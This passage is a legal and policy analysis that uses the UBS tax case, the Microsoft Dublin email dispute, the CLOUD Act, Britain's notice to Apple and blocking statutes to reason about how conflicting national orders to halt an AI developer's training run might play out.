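The judge was due to hear the case in mid-July. On 12 July the US government and UBS asked him to wait 15 days while the US and Swiss governments negotiated (Swiss Government, 2009). He agreed, and later granted two more delays. On 19 August the two governments signed a settlement, the *Agreement between the United States of America and the Swiss Confederation* (US Department of Justice).

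The IRS would make a new treaty request covering about 4,450 accounts. The Swiss tax authority would decide the first 500 cases within 90 days and the rest within 360. The United States dropped its enforcement suit at once but promised to withdraw the summons itself only in stages over 370 days. If the results fell far short, either government could take "proportionate rebalancing measures", but these could not place new obligations on UBS.

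The request covered 4,450 of the 52,000 accounts, less than 9 per cent. The US Justice Department still claimed, in *U.S. Discloses Terms of Agreement with Swiss Government Regarding UBS*, that it would receive substantially all the accounts it had been interested in. It also expected to learn about others from the clients. The governments kept the selection criteria secret for 90 days, so clients with undeclared accounts could not tell whether theirs were among the 4,450. Clients who confessed to the IRS before 23 September, and before the IRS had their files, could qualify for a voluntary disclosure programme with set penalties.

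### The Swiss courts object

The Swiss government had promised more than Swiss law allowed. On 21 January 2010, the Federal Administrative Court ruled for a UBS client who wanted her account kept secret. It held that failing to declare income or file an American tax form was not "tax fraud or the like", according to the court's *Legal Assistance Proceedings in the Case of UBS* (2010). It classed the August settlement as only an understanding about how to apply the 1996 treaty, so the settlement could not extend the treaty to ordinary evasion. The government could not appeal.

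The two governments therefore signed a protocol on 31 March 2010 that turned the settlement into a treaty overriding the earlier law, and they applied it provisionally from that day. The Swiss parliament approved it on 17 June. In July the court accepted the amended version in another test case and let the tax authority release a client's data. The IRS withdrew the summons on 15 November, according to SEM's *Agreement between the United States of America and Switzerland*, a Swiss government timeline.

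Swiss courts took until July 2011 to settle whether the first handover was lawful. FINMA had relied on its powers to protect a bank in danger of insolvency. On 5 January 2010 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that these powers did not allow it to give clients' data to a foreign government. The Federal Supreme Court then agreed on that point but upheld the handover. It held that the authorities may act without a specific statute to avert a grave and immediate danger, and that FINMA could use this general power because it had the government's approval.

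The clients had argued, citing a parliamentary inquiry, that UBS had asked the Americans for the threatening letter. If so, the bank had helped create the emergency that justified breaking its clients' secrecy. The Supreme Court still found that FINMA had good reason to expect charges. In an interview with Vonplon (2011), law professor Peter Kunz called the decision wrong and deeply troubling for the rule of law.

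Even a victory would have come too late for the clients. The Americans had held the files for 29 months and by August 2009 had already used them to convict four people. The Supreme Court acknowledged that judges can hardly ever review such an order in time, because the authorities carry it out immediately.

### What each government could threaten

The threat of indictment was powerful because UBS was already weak. In October 2008 it had run so short of cash that its survival was in doubt, and the Swiss government and central bank had stepped in, according to the parliamentary inquiry's report, the Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen's *Die Behörden unter dem Druck der Finanzkrise* (2010). Clients were withdrawing money, and many of the bank's assets were hard to sell. Criminal charges could have started a run long before any trial. In February 2009 there was no orderly way to wind up the bank and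 protect the services the Swiss economy depended on, according to FINMA's *UBS client data* (2011). American authorities could also reach UBS's large business in the United States, including the brokerage Paine Webber, whatever Switzerland did.

Carrying out the threat was risky for the United States too. The government gave up further penalties because of the financial crisis and after consulting the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, according to the deferred prosecution agreement quoted by the tax-law blog Federal Tax Crimes (2009). Prosecutors wanted names and money, and the bank's collapse could have spread the crisis to its American creditors.

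The files were in Switzerland. Washington also wanted a revised tax treaty that would make it easier to obtain information about tax evasion, and Switzerland could withhold that too. Doris Leuthard, the Swiss economics minister, told an American business audience in July that parliament was unlikely to ratify the revision while the lawsuit remained unresolved.

The Miami judge could not have arranged this exchange, because he could only weigh the two countries' interests and then enforce the summons or refuse to. If he had enforced it, UBS might have faced fines, a Swiss seizure of its data and a revived criminal case, and the IRS might still have received no names. If he had refused, the IRS would have had only the files it already held and whatever clients volunteered. Only the governments could change Swiss law, trade one treaty for another and assign some 70 lawyers, tax specialists and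 auditors to work through the accounts. The court's deadline may be why, after a year of argument, they settled within six weeks of the Swiss threat to seize the data.

### Applying the UBS solution to a halt order

An AI developer could escape a true conflict as UBS did in February, by receiving a new order from its own government. Suppose A has told Pellworth to halt a training run and B has ordered the subsidiary to continue it. If A persuades B's regulator to order the halt too, the subsidiary's directors can stop the run without breaking B's law. In return, A might offer B a share of the safety findings or guaranteed access to another model. The two governments could also divide the work, as the US and Switzerland divided the UBS accounts, by stopping the largest run and letting smaller experiments continue.

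B's ministers would need the legal power to keep such a bargain. Otherwise a customer or minority shareholder might persuade a court in B to cancel the halt, much as one account holder blocked the UBS settlement. Even quick approval of a treaty would be slow for a halt. The Swiss parliament approved the amended UBS agreement less than three months after the governments signed it.

The comparison is weakest on timing, because a training run would progress every day during negotiations, while the UBS files stayed where they were. Waiting could have let some American tax claims expire, but the settlement prevented this by keeping the civil case formally open, according to the Federal Office of Justice's *UBS* (2009). In the six months between the Miami suit and the settlement, Pellworth's 25,000 chips in B could do as much computing as the whole group does in about 45 days. A would probably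 insist on a pause before it negotiated, and B's order forbids a pause. The Miami judge had an easier task because he could postpone the hearing without giving either government what it wanted.

Mistakes would also have different consequences for an AI developer than for UBS. UBS could not take back a client's name once the US government had it, so the cautious course was to leave the files in Switzerland until the law was clear. For a developer ordered to halt a training run, the cautious course is usually to stop first and contest the order afterwards, unless A also demands a copy of the weights.

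Switzerland had also begun to abandon the position it gave up in the settlement. In March 2009, five months earlier, it announced that it would start sharing information on tax evasion under its treaties. Both governments wanted UBS to survive. A and B may have much less to trade than the United States and Switzerland did if B believes its defence depends on finishing Pellworth's model and A believes the model could cause a catastrophe.

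## Does control from headquarters count for more than where the servers are?

The Swiss government could threaten to seize UBS's client data because the data were in Switzerland. Location matters less when staff in another country can open the same files. In 2013, American investigators wanted Microsoft to retrieve emails stored in Ireland this way. The resulting lawsuit lasted more than four years and ended without a Supreme Court ruling because Congress made control, rather than location, the test. If engineers at a developer's headquarters can stop a training job abroad just as easily, the choice between control and location also affects how far a halt order reaches.

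### The emails in Dublin

On 4 December 2013 James Francis, a federal magistrate judge in New York, issued a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft email account. He had found probable cause to believe that someone was using the account for drug trafficking. The government served the warrant at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington.

Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States, but the messages were in Dublin, in a data centre run by a wholly owned subsidiary. According to the Second Circuit's appeal ruling, *Microsoft v. United States* (2016), Microsoft's system had moved the account to a data centre near the country the customer entered when signing up, so that it would load faster, and then deleted the messages from its American servers. Microsoft did not check whether the customer had entered the correct country. Staff at some American offices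 could still collect the messages with a database program.

Microsoft asked Francis to cancel the part of the warrant that covered Dublin, and he refused. He reasoned that a warrant under the Stored Communications Act of 1986 works like a subpoena, because no officer enters a building and the company itself finds the material and hands it over, and that a company that receives a subpoena must produce whatever it controls, wherever that is. Chief Judge Loretta Preska agreed. She then held Microsoft in contempt, with its consent, because that made it certain the company could appeal.

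In July 2016 three judges of the Second Circuit reversed her decision. Both sides accepted that the 1986 Act did not apply abroad, but they disagreed about whether this warrant would operate in the United States or abroad. Judges decide that by identifying the statute's "focus", the conduct or interest that Congress mainly meant to regulate or protect, and where it is located. Judge Susan Carney's majority opinion found that the Act focused on the privacy of stored messages, and that Microsoft would invade that privacy in Dublin, where it would access the messages. Neither the company's nationality nor the customer's home, which the court did not know, made a difference.

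Carney also distinguished older cases in which companies had surrendered records held abroad. She wrote that those companies were producing their own business records, whereas Microsoft was holding someone else's emails.

The third judge, Lynch (2016), agreed with the result but thought the government's arguments were stronger than Carney had acknowledged, and urged Congress to revise "a badly outdated statute". The government asked the full court to rehear the case, but three judges stood aside and the other eight split evenly in January 2017, which left the ruling in place.

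### Dublin or Redmond?

The opinions that accompanied the tied vote in the Second Circuit's *Microsoft Corp. v. United States* (2017) contain the best arguments on both sides. Judge Dennis Jacobs wrote that the warrant commanded a company in the United States to act there, since Microsoft "need only touch some keys in Redmond". He argued that electronic files differ from papers in a cabinet because a provider can split one file among several countries and move the pieces for its own convenience, so a rule based on location makes the reach of the law depend on network maintenance. Judge José Cabranes added that an American criminal could put his emails beyond a warrant by telling Microsoft that he lived abroad.

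Carney replied that data are stored somewhere even if staff can recall them instantly, and that no state had given up authority over data inside its borders. Ireland had told the court that it would quickly consider a request under its legal-assistance treaty with the United States. She also tested the government's theory on a harder case, in which an Irish email company has a branch in America and American investigators want an Irish citizen's messages from a server in Ireland. Irish law forbids the disclosure. Under the government's theory, the demand would be purely domestic because the branch could retrieve the messages.

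The theory also invites retaliation, since any country where Microsoft has an office could demand Americans' emails from servers in America. Jacobs shared this worry and wanted Congress to consider it, though he did not think it could change the meaning of the 1986 Act. The US government had itself taken the other side in a 2014 brief about Arab Bank, where it complained that American judges had given foreign bank-secrecy laws too little weight.

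Jacobs seems right that a location rule is hard to administer and easy to abuse. But his account omits half of the retrieval, which takes place in both countries because the employee presses a key in Redmond and a machine in Dublin responds. Studying the technology more closely will not show which half should count. That is a choice about whose interests deserve protection, and a legislature is better placed to make it than a court reading a law from 1986.

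### What the CLOUD Act changed

After the Supreme Court had agreed to hear the case, Congress passed the *CLOUD Act*, which the president signed on 23 March 2018. The act requires communications and remote-computing providers to "preserve, backup, or disclose" customers' messages and records within their "possession, custody, or control", whether these are inside or outside the United States. The government then obtained a new warrant for the same account. On 17 April, in *United States v. Microsoft Corporation*, the Supreme Court declared the old dispute moot, set aside the Second Circuit's judgment and told the lower courts to cancel the contempt finding.

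According to the law-review article *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020), control thus replaced location as the deciding factor. But the Act does not define control. In ordinary lawsuits, some American courts ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain a document, and others ask whether it can obtain the document in practice. The two tests can produce different results within a corporate group. For example, a parent company's engineers may be able to open every file on a subsidiary's servers even though local law gives them no right to do so.

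The US Department of Justice acknowledges that providers and their data may be subject to more than one country's laws. For such cases, the Act created a motion to quash, which asks a judge to cancel or narrow the demand, but few companies can use it. The provider must serve the public and must normally file within 14 days. It must reasonably believe that the customer is neither an American nor a US resident, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". A government qualifies only if it has a data-sharing agreement in force with the United States and gives providers a similar chance to object to its own demands. Neither the customer nor the foreign government can file the motion.

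The judge may grant it only if disclosure really would break the foreign law, the customer really is foreign, and the interests of justice require it. On that last point the judge considers:

- the American interest in the investigation and the other government's interest in preventing disclosure;
- the penalties that the provider or its employees could face;
- the customer's location, nationality and links with the United States;
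- the provider's own ties to the United States;
- the importance of the information; and
- whether investigators could get it in time by a less damaging route.

If American officials are acting for a foreign investigator, the interest of the investigator's country also counts. Companies that cannot use the motion may still ask for comity under common law.

The Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains that the second half of the Act covers agreements with other countries. Britain's took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. These agreements let investigators in one country send orders about serious crime directly to a provider in the other, and each country removes its legal barriers to the provider's compliance. British orders may not target Americans or anyone in the United States, and American orders may not target people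 in Britain.

The motion to quash is an odd remedy because it is available only for countries with these agreements, which have already removed most of the legal conflicts. Microsoft could not have used it in 2018, because Ireland had no agreement. France still had none in June 2025, when a French Senate inquiry questioned the company about public-sector data. Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's head of public and legal affairs, testified under oath. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American government without French consent. He said that he could not, but that this had never happened. He had little choice but to say he could not guarantee it, since keeping the servers in France does not release the American parent from American law.

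### Apple's missing keys

A company can also design a product to store data that the company cannot read. Apple did this with Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts iCloud backups and other files with keys stored only on the user's devices. Apple has the files in its data centres, but if served with a warrant, it can hand over only encrypted copies.

Britain tried to make Apple keep the ability to read iCloud users' data. Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, a secret order to maintain the means of complying with later demands for data. The notice can require work outside Britain. The notice Apple reportedly received in early 2025 covered iCloud users worldwide, according to a court filing described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

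In February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature from new users in Britain and said existing users would have to turn it off, as Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* recounts. This probably gave the government much of what it wanted for British users, because Apple would again hold the keys to their backups. The withdrawal did not make the backups of people elsewhere accessible. Apple also challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about British surveillance.

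American officials objected to Britain's claim over Americans' data. JURIST's *UK withdraws Apple data access mandate amidst pressure from US* reported concern that Britain's capability notice to Apple broke the 2022 data agreement, which restricts the targeting of Americans and "does not create any obligation that providers be capable of decrypting data". The second provision helps Apple less than it appears to, because Britain can still create a duty to decrypt in its own law. The restriction on targeting is a better argument, but it governs demands for particular people's data, and a capability notice does not require Apple to hand over anyone's data without a later order.

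No court decided the point. In July 2025 a British official told the *Financial Times* that the Home Office would basically have to back down, and in August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The newspaper reported in October that Britain had issued a new order the month before, and that Washington was no longer pressing Britain to back down. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) set out this history in the tribunal's judgment of 19 November 2026. The new order concerned only users in Britain, according to Channel Insider's *Apple Challenges New UK Demand for Access to Encrypted iCloud Data* (2026). Apple's first case lapsed because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

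The November judgment confirmed that Apple had received a notice, which the government had refused to admit for almost two years. Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the tribunal did not decide whether the notice was lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. A government spokesperson told Martin that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police.

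Britain had a legal power that reached Apple's systems worldwide but, by these accounts, narrowed its demand to its own residents after a stronger ally complained. A state that issues a halt order based on control of the company could do the same. It may have full legal authority over the company and still limit the order to the operations its allies agree to halt.

The secrecy of the notice would be a serious problem in a halt. Two members of Congress told the tribunal, in a letter that Carmichael and colleagues quote, that Apple needed British permission to discuss the matter with its own government. Britain allowed it to brief the vice president, the attorney general and their staff, but not to give Congress further details. A developer under a secret halt order could not warn a second government that a service there was about to stop, and the two governments could not start negotiating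 until the second one found out for itself.

### Copying an email and stopping a job

Suppose an engineer at a developer's headquarters in state A can log in to a data centre in state B and cancel a training job. A's government can order the parent company to have the job cancelled. It needs no help from B's police or courts, and B's government may not learn of the order until the chips go idle.

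The legal basis for such an order would depend on how A wrote its halt law. Under Jacobs's reasoning, the order is domestic because A is telling a person in A to press keys in A. Under Carney's reasoning, a judge would first ask what the law focuses on. If it focuses on the decision to train a dangerous model, the order is domestic, because the directors make that decision at headquarters. If it focuses on the training, the order is extraterritorial, because the training happens on chips in B. A's legislature could avoid the argument by copying the CLOUD Act's formula and covering every training run within a developer's control, regardless of where the chips are.

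The CLOUD Act itself could not support a halt. It requires providers to preserve, back up or disclose files, which leaves the originals where they were. Had Microsoft sent the Dublin emails to New York, the customer would still have had every message, and Ireland would have lost only some authority over what happens on its soil. Cancelling a job deprives B of something it was using. Its researchers lose the run, or its hospitals lose a model they rely on, and the data centre's owner has idle machines. A saved checkpoint preserves the progress made so far but provides no service while the job is stopped. The 1986 Act also separates these harms, forbidding intruders to obtain stored messages and also to alter them or block access to them.

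B would therefore have a stronger complaint than Ireland had, but A may also have a stronger reason to act. The Dublin emails were evidence about drug dealing, and investigators could have asked Ireland for them. If A is right that a model being trained in B could attack computer networks everywhere, the danger to A is the same wherever the chips are.

A could take the gentler step of ordering the parent to stop contributing from home. The parent would withdraw its engineers and stop sending code and updated weights, but would leave the machines in B alone. B could hardly claim a right to the labour of people in A. But the order would do little to stop a subsidiary that already had what it needed to finish the run.

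### Who can reach Pellworth's chips?

Other offices besides headquarters may have this kind of control. Most of Pellworth's scientists work in B, and they would need to start and stop experiments on the group's machines in other countries. Suppose senior staff in both A and B can cancel any job on any of the 100,000 chips. The table shows how many chips each state's halt order could reach under each rule.

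| State | If location decides | If control decides |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| B | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| C | 15,000 | 15,000 |

No state can stop the whole run alone if authority depends on where the servers are. If it depends on control from headquarters, either A or B can stop all of it. A government that ordered a halt would then get its way if the other had only permitted the work. If the other had ordered the work to continue, the two would conflict over the entire run instead of part of it.

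A's government might stop supporting the control rule if B used it. B could order scientists there to shut down jobs on 60,000 chips in A, under the same rule that lets A order its engineers to shut down jobs in B. This reciprocity problem worried both Carney and Jacobs, and it is more serious for a developer whose researchers mostly work outside the parent company's country.

Headquarters can also lose control suddenly. If the subsidiary's engineers lock it out of their machines, A's order reaches only 75,000 chips. A could try to prevent this with its own version of the notice to Apple, requiring the parent to keep a working means of stopping every job in the group. Pellworth could also follow Apple's example and deliberately give up control. It might require one employee in A and one in B to approve any cancellation, so that neither government could stop a job by ordering staff in its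 own territory to do so. If Pellworth introduced that rule after A had started talking about a halt, a court in A would probably treat the company's inability to comply as self-inflicted.

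## What happens when a second state forbids a company to obey the first?

The closest precedent for a second state telling a company to disobey a halt order is the 1982 dispute over a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. The United States claimed authority over factories in Europe that Americans owned or that used technology licensed by Americans. Several European governments told the companies to carry on anyway.

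### The Siberian pipeline

After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Ronald Reagan blamed Moscow and restricted exports of American oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. General Electric could no longer supply the rotors that European manufacturers needed to build compressors for a Soviet gas pipeline, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies working under American licences. The extended ban covered even goods with no American parts and contracts already signed (Cogswell, 1984, *In the Wake of the Pipeline Embargo*). A company that obeyed might therefore owe its Soviet customer damages.

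The European Community (1982) sent Washington formal objections on 12 August. It argued that a company's nationality depends on where it is incorporated and has its registered office, and that goods and technology have no nationality. It also pointed out that the American statute behind the ban forbade American companies to join foreign boycotts of friendly countries.

Dresser France, a subsidiary of Dresser Industries of Dallas, had agreed to supply 21 compressors built with its parent's technology. In August the French government requisitioned the compressors and ordered the company to deliver them. Employees who refused faced civil and criminal penalties. On 26 August the company shipped the first three.

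According to Appleton's *Dresser Industries* (1984), the US Commerce Department applied for an order against Dresser France two hours after the Soviet ship sailed and obtained it the same day. The order barred the company from any transaction involving American goods or technical data. Twelve days later the department narrowed the order to oil and gas. The department imposed similar penalties on the French contractor Creusot-Loire, on Nuovo Pignone in Italy, and on AEG-Kanis and Mannesmann in West Germany.

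On 2 August the British trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, used the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 to forbid four companies to comply with the American ban. One of them, John Brown Engineering, shipped six turbines containing General Electric rotors and lost its American export privileges on 9 September.

Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, agreed to sell a French company 2,400 strings of geophones, instruments used to search for oil and gas, for delivery to the Soviet Union. It then refused to deliver them, citing the American ban, and the French company sued in the Netherlands. In *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982), a judge in The Hague considered whether international law allowed the United States to regulate the sale. He decided that Sensor was Dutch, that the ban served foreign policy more than American security, and that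 the sale would have no direct harmful effect inside the United States. He ordered Sensor to deliver the geophones.

Dresser asked an American court to suspend the penalty, pleading foreign compulsion. The government replied that Dresser France had encouraged the French order and had never sought release from it. The judge refused to suspend the penalty while the case was pending. No court gave a final ruling, because Reagan lifted the ban on 13 November, 79 days after the American order against Dresser France.

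All these manufacturers eventually obeyed their own governments and lost access to American technology as a result. A compressor maker with finished goods on the dock could withstand that for a few months. An AI subsidiary that depends on its parent's code and a steady supply of American chips would be harmed much sooner.

### How blocking statutes work

France gave one company a direct order. A blocking statute is more general: it forbids compliance with a whole foreign law. The EU adopted its statute in 1996, in response to American measures on Cuba, Iran and Libya. The main clauses of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* (1996) work like this:

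- Article 2 gives anyone whose interests a listed foreign law affects 30 days to tell the European Commission. In a company, the duty falls on directors and managers.
- Article 4 prevents courts in the EU from recognising or enforcing foreign decisions that apply a listed law.
- Article 5 forbids compliance, directly or through a subsidiary, "actively or by deliberate omission". The Commission may authorise compliance if disobedience would seriously damage the company's interests or the EU's.
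- Article 6 lets those who lose money because of a listed law recover it from whoever caused the loss, if necessary by seizing that party's assets in the EU.
- Article 9 leaves penalties to the member states. Germany's maximum fine is €500,000.

Article 11 extends these duties to every company incorporated in the EU. An American developer's German subsidiary would have to obey the statute, but a branch of the American company would not count as an EU company.

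The statute applies only to the laws in its annex, currently American measures on Cuba and Iran, so it does not block any order about AI. The Commission can add a law to the annex, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments normally have two months to object. When the United States brought back its Iran sanctions in 2018, the Commission adopted the update on 6 June and it took effect on 7 August. During a similar delay, a developer might obey a halt order and lose the staff it needs to resume.

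Britain's 1980 Act is faster, because a minister can name a foreign measure in an order and then direct particular companies not to comply. Section 1 covers foreign measures that regulate international trade and threaten British trading interests. An export ban on a model would fit this better than a foreign safety law on training. The minister can also require companies to report foreign demands, and can allow compliance in specified cases. Section 2 lets ministers forbid companies to give documents to foreign authorities. Disobedience can bring an unlimited fine but no prison sentence. Section 5 bars British courts from enforcing foreign judgments for multiple damages, such as the triple damages in American competition cases, and section 6 lets a British company that has paid such damages sue to recover the part that exceeds the actual loss. Britain also kept a version of *Council Regulation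 (EC) No 2271/96* (1996) after it left the EU, and the Secretary of State now decides who may comply.

### China's first blocking orders

China's commerce ministry issued its Blocking Rules in January 2021 and did not use them for five years. In that time China often criticised American sanctions but quietly let its companies comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s Rare Defiance of US Sanctions Sparks Showdown Over Banks* (2026).

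That changed on 2 May 2026, when the ministry forbade compliance with American sanctions on five Chinese refineries accused of buying Iranian oil. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) explains that the order binds foreign nationals in China and foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries, whatever the companies' global policies require. Companies that disobey face warnings, corrective orders and fines, but the rules do not set the amount. A company can ask the ministry for an exemption, or ask the US Treasury for a licence to deal with the refineries, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs suggests.

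Chinese companies can also sue those who comply with foreign sanctions. In early 2026 Haiyue, a state-controlled energy company, sued the Chinese subsidiaries of two American banks over a payment of about $40 million that the banks had frozen or passed to the US Treasury, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026). Courts in Beijing and Shanghai accepted the cases, although Haiyue itself was not under sanctions.

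A newer decree, State Council Order 835, matters more for AI because it covers any foreign measure that China considers an improper claim of authority beyond the foreign state's borders, not only trade restrictions. It took effect on 13 April 2026, according to Reed Smith. China first used it a month later, to stop companies from helping an EU investigation into subsidies for Nuctech, a maker of security scanners. The 2021 rules bind people and companies in China, but Debevoise notes that Order 835 arguably applies abroad too. If another country ordered a developer to halt work in Shanghai, Beijing could use Order 835 without having to describe the halt as a trade sanction.

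While China's commerce ministry was forbidding companies to obey Washington, its financial regulator reportedly advised banks to hold off on new loans to the five refineries, according to the law firm Steptoe (2026). A bank that followed this advice would have helped achieve part of what the American sanctions were meant to do.

### Bank Melli and the problem of motive

A blocking statute forbids a company to stop work in order to obey a foreign state, but the company can give a different reason for stopping. The EU Court of Justice considered this problem in *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland*, decided on 21 December 2021.

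Telekom Deutschland provided telephone and internet services to the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank. The United States put the bank back on its sanctions list in November 2018, and Telekom cancelled the contracts less than two weeks later. Telekom's corporate group earned about half its turnover in the United States. The bank said the cancellation broke Article 5.

The court held that Article 5 applies even when no American official has given the company an order. A company may still end a contract without giving reasons, if national law allows that. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that the company was obeying a listed American law, the company has to prove that it had a different motive. If it fails, a national court can cancel the termination, unless that would cause the company disproportionate losses. In weighing those losses, the national court should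 consider whether the company asked the Commission for permission to comply with the American law.

If a developer in B halted a training run the day after A ordered it to, it could say that it had independently decided the model was dangerous. Under the Bank Melli test, the timing would count against it, and it would need evidence such as test results and minutes of earlier meetings. The explanation might well be true, since developers do pause work for safety reasons, but a company that halted only out of fear of A would have reason to give the same one.

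### What companies did

Many European companies left Iran after the American sanctions returned in 2018, despite the EU statute. Total, the French oil company, gave unusually clear reasons. American banks took part in more than 90 per cent of its financing, American investors held more than 30 per cent of its shares, and it had over $10 billion of capital in the United States. By contrast, it had spent less than €40 million on its Iranian gas project. It asked Washington for a waiver and left when it did not get one.

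SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, cut off a number of Iranian banks in November 2018. One of the American laws in the EU annex provides for sanctions against anyone who provides such services to certain Iranian banks. SWIFT said it was protecting the stability and integrity of the global financial system and did not mention American law. It had also disconnected Iranian banks in 2012, but that time EU law required it to.

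Smaller companies could not always leave freely. Pipe Survey International, a Dutch company, stopped inspecting pipelines for an Iranian customer and argued that the risk of American sanctions excused it. In April 2020, the Rotterdam District Court ruled that the risk alone was not force majeure (an event beyond a party's control that excuses it from a contract), according to Tehran Bureau's *Dutch court finds “force majeure” argument inadmissible*.

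On 18 July 2025, the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 per cent. Nayara has about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity and 7 per cent of its petrol stations, according to S&P Global. Microsoft then suspended Nayara's email and other services. Nayara sued for breach of contract in Delhi, complaining that Microsoft had acted on its own reading of EU law, according to WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025). The court gave formal notice of the case on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing, according to Rediff (2025). The court closed the case but allowed Nayara to return if the problem recurred.

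No judge had ordered Microsoft to reconnect Nayara, and India had no blocking statute. It was also doubtful that EU sanctions bound an American company serving an Indian customer from outside the EU, so Microsoft may have decided it had been too cautious. Nayara had more trouble getting its shipping suppliers back. Shipowners wanted to end their contracts, and the refinery had to cut production, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025).

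### What decides a company's choice

Companies seem to compare everything each government could take from them, and the fine is rarely the main consideration. Telekom risked a fine of up to €500,000 in Germany, but in the United States it risked losing business that made up half its group's turnover. Total's Iranian project was tiny compared with its American business and financing. The United States can usually take more because so many companies need dollars, American customers or American technology.

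Yet Dresser France also had much to lose in America, and it shipped the compressors. Its goods and workers were in France, where the government was prepared to seize the goods and prosecute the workers. The EU could not have made Total drill for gas in Iran. Belgian officials could at least have entered SWIFT's headquarters, but they did not. Keeping the connection open would also have achieved little if foreign banks had refused to send messages to Iran. The ability to intervene physically helps a government that is willing to use it and needs nothing from abroad to keep the work going, as with the Fruehauf trailers.

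Criminal liability can also divide a company, because employees worry most about prosecution in the country where they live. Dresser's French staff had reason to fear a French prosecutor more than the Commerce Department. China's rules allow authorities to restrict people from entering or leaving the country, and a foreign manager in Shanghai would find such a restriction more alarming than a fine on her employer.

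These are only a few cases, and most concern sales to countries under sanctions. Under a halt order, the company's own view of the danger would also matter. A developer that privately agrees with A about a model's risks will look for a way to obey A, and B's blocking law may change only the reason it gives for doing so.

### Do blocking laws fail?

The usual criticism of blocking laws is that companies value access to the American market more than compliance with them. TRT World Research Centre's *A Shield with Gaps* argues that the EU cannot make its companies put European law ahead of that access, so its statute risks being little more than symbolic. The statute can also hurt the companies it is supposed to protect, because a European bank caught between the two laws faces another possible fine, while the American officials who created the problem lose nothing.

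The EU's own caution supports the criticism. On 9 October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court, which is based in The Hague. Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urged the Commission to extend the statute promptly to protect the court. A month later Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, called the statute a last resort, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026). Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor* reported that on 4 December the justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, still would not say whether the EU would use it. One American exemption for dealings with the court expires on 7 April 2027. The Atlantic Council points out that extending the statute would also put Dutch banks with American operations in a difficult position.

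The opposing argument is that these laws influence governments by turning a company's problem into a dispute between states, after which the state that imposed the restriction may grant exemptions. Reagan dropped the pipeline ban after five months of European defiance. In May 1998, a year and a half after the EU adopted its statute, the Clinton administration waived sanctions on Total and two partners for an earlier Iranian gas project. After China's order of May 2026, President Trump said he was considering lifting the sanctions on the five refineries, according to media reports cited by Morrison Foerster. China Economic Review's *China warns of retaliation against Washington's Iran sanctions* (2026) reported that new American sanctions that August avoided large Chinese banks, and that Beijing threatened to retaliate if Washington went much further.

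A blocking law was only part of the pressure in each of these cases. In 1982 Washington wanted to repair its alliances, in 1998 the EU was also threatening a trade case over Cuba, and in 2026 Trump was about to host China's president. In 2018, by contrast, Britain, France and Germany asked for exemptions and Washington refused. Companies had already shipped equipment in 1982, and Total had signed its contract and stood by it in 1998, but in 2018 most large companies were leaving, so the American government could get what it wanted without punishing anyone. A blocking law probably wins exemptions only if some companies disobey the foreign order long enough to make enforcing it damaging to the state that issued it.

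That condition is worrying for an AI halt because B would strengthen its bargaining position by keeping the training run going, which A considers dangerous.

### Pellworth's penalties

Suppose A orders the whole Pellworth group to halt a training run. Pellworth's subsidiary in B has 25,000 chips and could finish the run in 100 days. B forbids the subsidiary to obey A and orders it to finish. Pellworth makes $8 billion a year in profit in A and $1 billion in B. Each government threatens a daily fine, a six-month sales ban and prison.

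| Penalty | From A, if the run continues | From B, if the run stops |
|---|---|---|
| Fines over 100 days | $500 million, at $5 million a day | $100 million, at $1 million a day |
| Six-month sales ban | $4 billion | $500 million |
| Total | $4.5 billion | $600 million |
| Prison for directors | Up to ten years | Up to two years |

If both governments carry out their threats, stopping costs Pellworth $3.9 billion less than continuing. Even if Pellworth is sure that B will enforce its order, continuing saves money only if the chance that A enforces everything is below about 13 per cent. B would have to raise its fine to $40 million a day to match A. The subsidiary might be unable to pay that, and the parent could let it go bankrupt.

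The two scientists on the subsidiary's board could go to prison in B for stopping, so they would probably vote to continue. The parent's directors risk ten years in prison in A, so they would tell the subsidiary to stop and lock it out of the group's systems. Pellworth would split much as Dresser did, with each half obeying the government that could arrest its managers.

A could then bar the subsidiary from buying A's technology, as Washington did with Dresser France. That would probably harm the current run less than the next model, which would need new chips and software. B's ministers might therefore accept a compromise once the run was finished, when A had the least to gain from one. In an earlier bargain, B could authorise the subsidiary to pause for 30 days, as the EU can under Article 5, while inspectors from both countries examined the model and A suspended its fines.

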